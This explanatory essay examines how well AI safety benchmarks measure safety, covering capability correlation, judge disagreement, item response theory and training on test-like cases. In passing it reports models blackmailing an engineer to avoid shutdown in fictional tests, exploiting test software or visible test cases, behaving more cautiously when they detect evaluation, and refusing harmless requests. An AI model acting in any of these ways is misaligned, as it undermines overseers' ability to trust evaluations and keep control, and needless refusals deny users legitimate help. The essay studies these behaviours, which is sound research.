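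A safety score with a strong negative correlation to capability isn't independent of capability either. A model that knows nothing does very well on WMDP, which rewards a lack of hazardous knowledge. A researcher can therefore raise a WMDP score by damaging a model, though not just by making it more capable.

### Two ways to score calibration

Sometimes the problem lies in the metric. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. In a simplified form, it is the sum of two parts:

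(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that measures how much outcomes vary among answers given with the same confidence. Suppose model A is right 95% of the time but always claims to be certain, while model B is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. A scores 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05, and B scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A gets a much better score, even though it is overconfident and B is perfectly calibrated.

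Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score across language models. When they used only the calibration part of the Brier score, the correlation fell to 0.20.

### Does a correlation with capability matter?

A property can improve with capability and still matter. If a more capable model repeats fewer falsehoods, it misleads fewer people, whatever the reason for the improvement. Ren and colleagues mainly argue that if larger models will become more truthful anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it doesn't make a high TruthfulQA score meaningless.

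The argument also depends on the trend continuing. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post summarising the paper, notes that TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models. It adds that a high correlation may mean that a benchmark misses the cases in which greater capability does not make a system safer, and those could be the dangerous ones.

Another problem, raised by a commenter on the post, is that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the correlation may partly reflect when models were released. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by picking more models with safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on which models are chosen, but called them a practical starting point.

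### What the correlation does to the choice of methods

The correlation between general capability and safety scores is most misleading when papers compare methods on different models. Suppose each new generation of models gains 10 points on a truthfulness test, and a new honesty method adds 2. The next generation will then score 8 points higher without the method than the current one does with it, and whatever training its developers used will look better than the honesty method.

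Testing every method on the same model mostly solves this problem. The Brier score, for example, can be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model. But Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to this rule once a benchmark becomes popular. Early work on corrupted images used scores that controlled for general accuracy, and later papers gradually moved away from them.

Computing power can still be useful despite a low correlation. The best image defences on RobustBench depended on it, but their developers used it for adversarial training. Greater general capability did not by itself make models robust.

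### The same answers under different judges

Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested how much a safety score depends on the way researchers measure it. They used five benchmarks that base their categories of harm on the usage policies of major AI providers. They tested 13 open models: four ordinary chat models, three altered to remove their refusals and six that other developers had fine-tuned. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five benchmarks' judges scored that same answer, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and judge.

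The judges can produce very different results for the same set of prompts. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, its own judge classified 97% of the answers as unsafe, compared with about 45% for StrongREJECT's judge and about 12% for JailbreakBench's. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer as harmful, while JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details.

The models' unsafe rates varied more when the judge changed (median standard deviation 0.155) than when the prompts changed (0.099). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this suggestive, since the judge mattered more for only eight of the 13 models (p = 0.05). "Judge" here includes the instructions, scale and threshold as well as the model that does the scoring. Three of the five benchmarks use the same model, GPT-4o mini, so scoring differences among those three must come from the rest of the procedure.

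The top and bottom of the ranking changed little. One Gemma model was always among the three safest, and two of the models without refusals were always among the four least safe. The middle was much less stable, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions. A benchmark can therefore identify a very unsafe model fairly reliably, but developers often need to choose between models that are closer in safety.

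Agreement also depended on the type of harm. If a benchmark measures privacy violations, for example, its privacy ranking should agree more with other benchmarks' privacy rankings than with its own rankings for other harms.

| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
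| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten categories passed this check, all by small margins. The benchmarks gave fairly similar results for concrete harms such as fraud. For privacy, a model's rank depended more on which benchmark was used than on anything the benchmarks had in common.

### Benchmarks that share a name

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar checks on a much larger scale. The study tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and analysed the 48 that could distinguish the models and gave reliable rankings. Tests of the same general ability usually agreed, but tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often didn't, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero.

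Whether two benchmarks agree can depend more on their format than on their subject. Desai and colleagues measured how well a shared subject and a shared scoring format predicted agreement among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for subject. Similarly, one bias benchmark's rankings for race and gender agreed with each other more than the gender rankings from two different bias benchmarks did.

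BBQ, a popular test of social bias, may partly measure reasoning ability. In one question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. This accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

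Safety benchmarks can disagree without any of them being bad, because they may measure different things. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that it makes little sense to validate them against each other, since they target different harms. This is a fair objection to treating every disagreement as an error, but it is also a reason not to add their scores together and call the total a safety score.

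### How many kinds of safety do the tests measure?

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, addressed this question with a method from educational testing. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. Item response theory estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

probability of a safe answer = σ(a(θ − b))

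θ is the model's level on the trait, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates models, and σ turns any number into a probability. With a = 2 and b = 0, a model at θ = 1 gives a safe answer 88% of the time, and a model at θ = −1 only 12%.

The team applied this to eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 questions and 192 models. One trait explained 47% of the differences between models, and three traits explained 77%. They called the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

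Stricter refusal improves a model's results on HarmBench but worsens them on a test of needless refusals. The correlation between the two sets of scores was about −0.7, so Llama 2's tendency to refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones fits a general pattern. Models with that tendency score higher on an average made up mostly of refusal benchmarks.

The contextual harm trait is less convincing. It rests mainly on AdvBench and a set of health questions, the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by searching for set phrases. The trait may partly reflect that scoring method, which would fit what Desai and colleagues found. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their labels are summaries that have not necessarily been validated.

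Even a single benchmark can measure several traits at once. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, which combines several safety datasets into one score. On three of its four datasets related to harmful requests, the 81 models passed an average of 92% to 94% of the items, so these datasets barely distinguish between them. Only HarmBench results varied enough to analyse. A statistical model with separate traits for direct requests, requests with background information and copyright predicted those results clearly better than a model with one trait. Two AI models with the same HarmBench score can therefore fail in different ways.

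### Risks that benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can measure the risks it covers well and still miss most of what could go wrong. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only known types of risk with prepared triggers, and that just two look for problems nobody had anticipated.

In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. On such a test, a rude joke and working instructions for a weapon may each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. A method that prevents many minor failures can therefore score higher than one that prevents a few disastrous ones.

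### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence that a score can improve without behaviour improving to match. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The team tried several ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests.

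Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more data lowered it to about 1%.

The team then tried training data that looked quite different from the test. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Training on them produced the same improvement with about 1/28 as much text.

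Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had almost stopped blackmailing people after such training, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

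A leaderboard based on the blackmail test would have ranked the two training methods about equally. The audit is also a test, and Anthropic ran it on its own models, so it doesn't prove that one model is safer in ordinary use. But it shows that methods with similar scores can differ in ways the score doesn't measure.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) describe experiments that compare behaviour with and without monitoring. They also cite cases in which advanced models exploited the testing software or visible test cases instead of doing the task. They treat these cases as examples, not as estimates of how common the problem is, and warn that results depend heavily on the set-up.

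Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether statistics could expose such behaviour. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. A model that is cautious only on some questions produces an odd pattern of answers, passing hard questions and failing easy ones. The method caught at least 90% of the runs with selective caution but only 35% of those with caution throughout, at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. Also comparing each model's score with its earlier results raised detection to at least 94%.

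These models were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how often models recognise tests on their own or whether the method would catch a model trained to avoid detection. The comparison also needs earlier results from tests the model didn't recognise, which wouldn't exist if it had recognised every test since its release.

Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in fiction often do. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, which supports this explanation. The team also used models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail tests, so these models could not have read about them, though they could still have noticed that a scenario looked invented.

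### Does a good score predict less harm?

No published study appears to have tested whether models with better safety scores cause less harm once people use them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that safety research has barely begun to collect such evidence. This gap is serious because benchmark scores already influence which models companies release and buy.

Part of the difficulty is that benchmark designers and the people who see real failures rarely exchange information. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. The developers often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks, or for what. For their own safety testing, the participants in industry relied on deliberate attempts to break their models, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five people can't represent the whole field, but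 their accounts suggest that companies hold much of the relevant evidence.

As an intermediate step, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make it. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so it failed about twice as often on the second group. Requests involving hate or toxicity were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations. The expected number of unsafe answers per 100,000 queries is therefore about 1.1 for self-harm and 6.9 for hate or toxicity, roughly six times as many.

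This measure reflects real use better than a raw refusal rate, but it estimates how often unsafe answers occur, not how much harm they do. Without a weight for severity, it would understate the importance of rare requests for help with a biological weapon.

### Do the proposed remedies change rankings?

A better safety measure affects which methods survive only if it changes which ones rank highest. Some of the proposed remedies clearly change how models rank. Removing accuracy from the calibration score reorders them, as the drop in correlation from 0.96 to 0.20 implies. Reporting needless refusals separately also reorders them, because the most cautious models tend to do worst on that measure. Using a different judge reorders the models in the middle of the ranking, but determining which order is right requires evidence from outside the benchmarks.

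Other remedies would not change how models are ranked, or have not been shown to. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, which would help readers interpret a score but leave the ranking the same. Yu and colleagues' example of weighting by frequency covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would change.

A shortened benchmark is meant to rank models the same way as the full one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten well-chosen questions to reproduce HarmBench's ranking of models with a correlation of at least 0.92. Using so few questions makes it much easier to test models often, but if the full benchmark doesn't measure safety, the short version doesn't either.

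Almost all of this evidence concerns rankings of models, but which methods survive depends on comparisons between methods. The main exception is the separate audit in "Teaching Claude Why", which distinguished two training methods that had done equally well on the original test when applied to the same model. Such an audit works only while developers keep it out of training. Anthropic used cases like the blackmail test to train only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and now uses the test to check training that doesn't resemble it.
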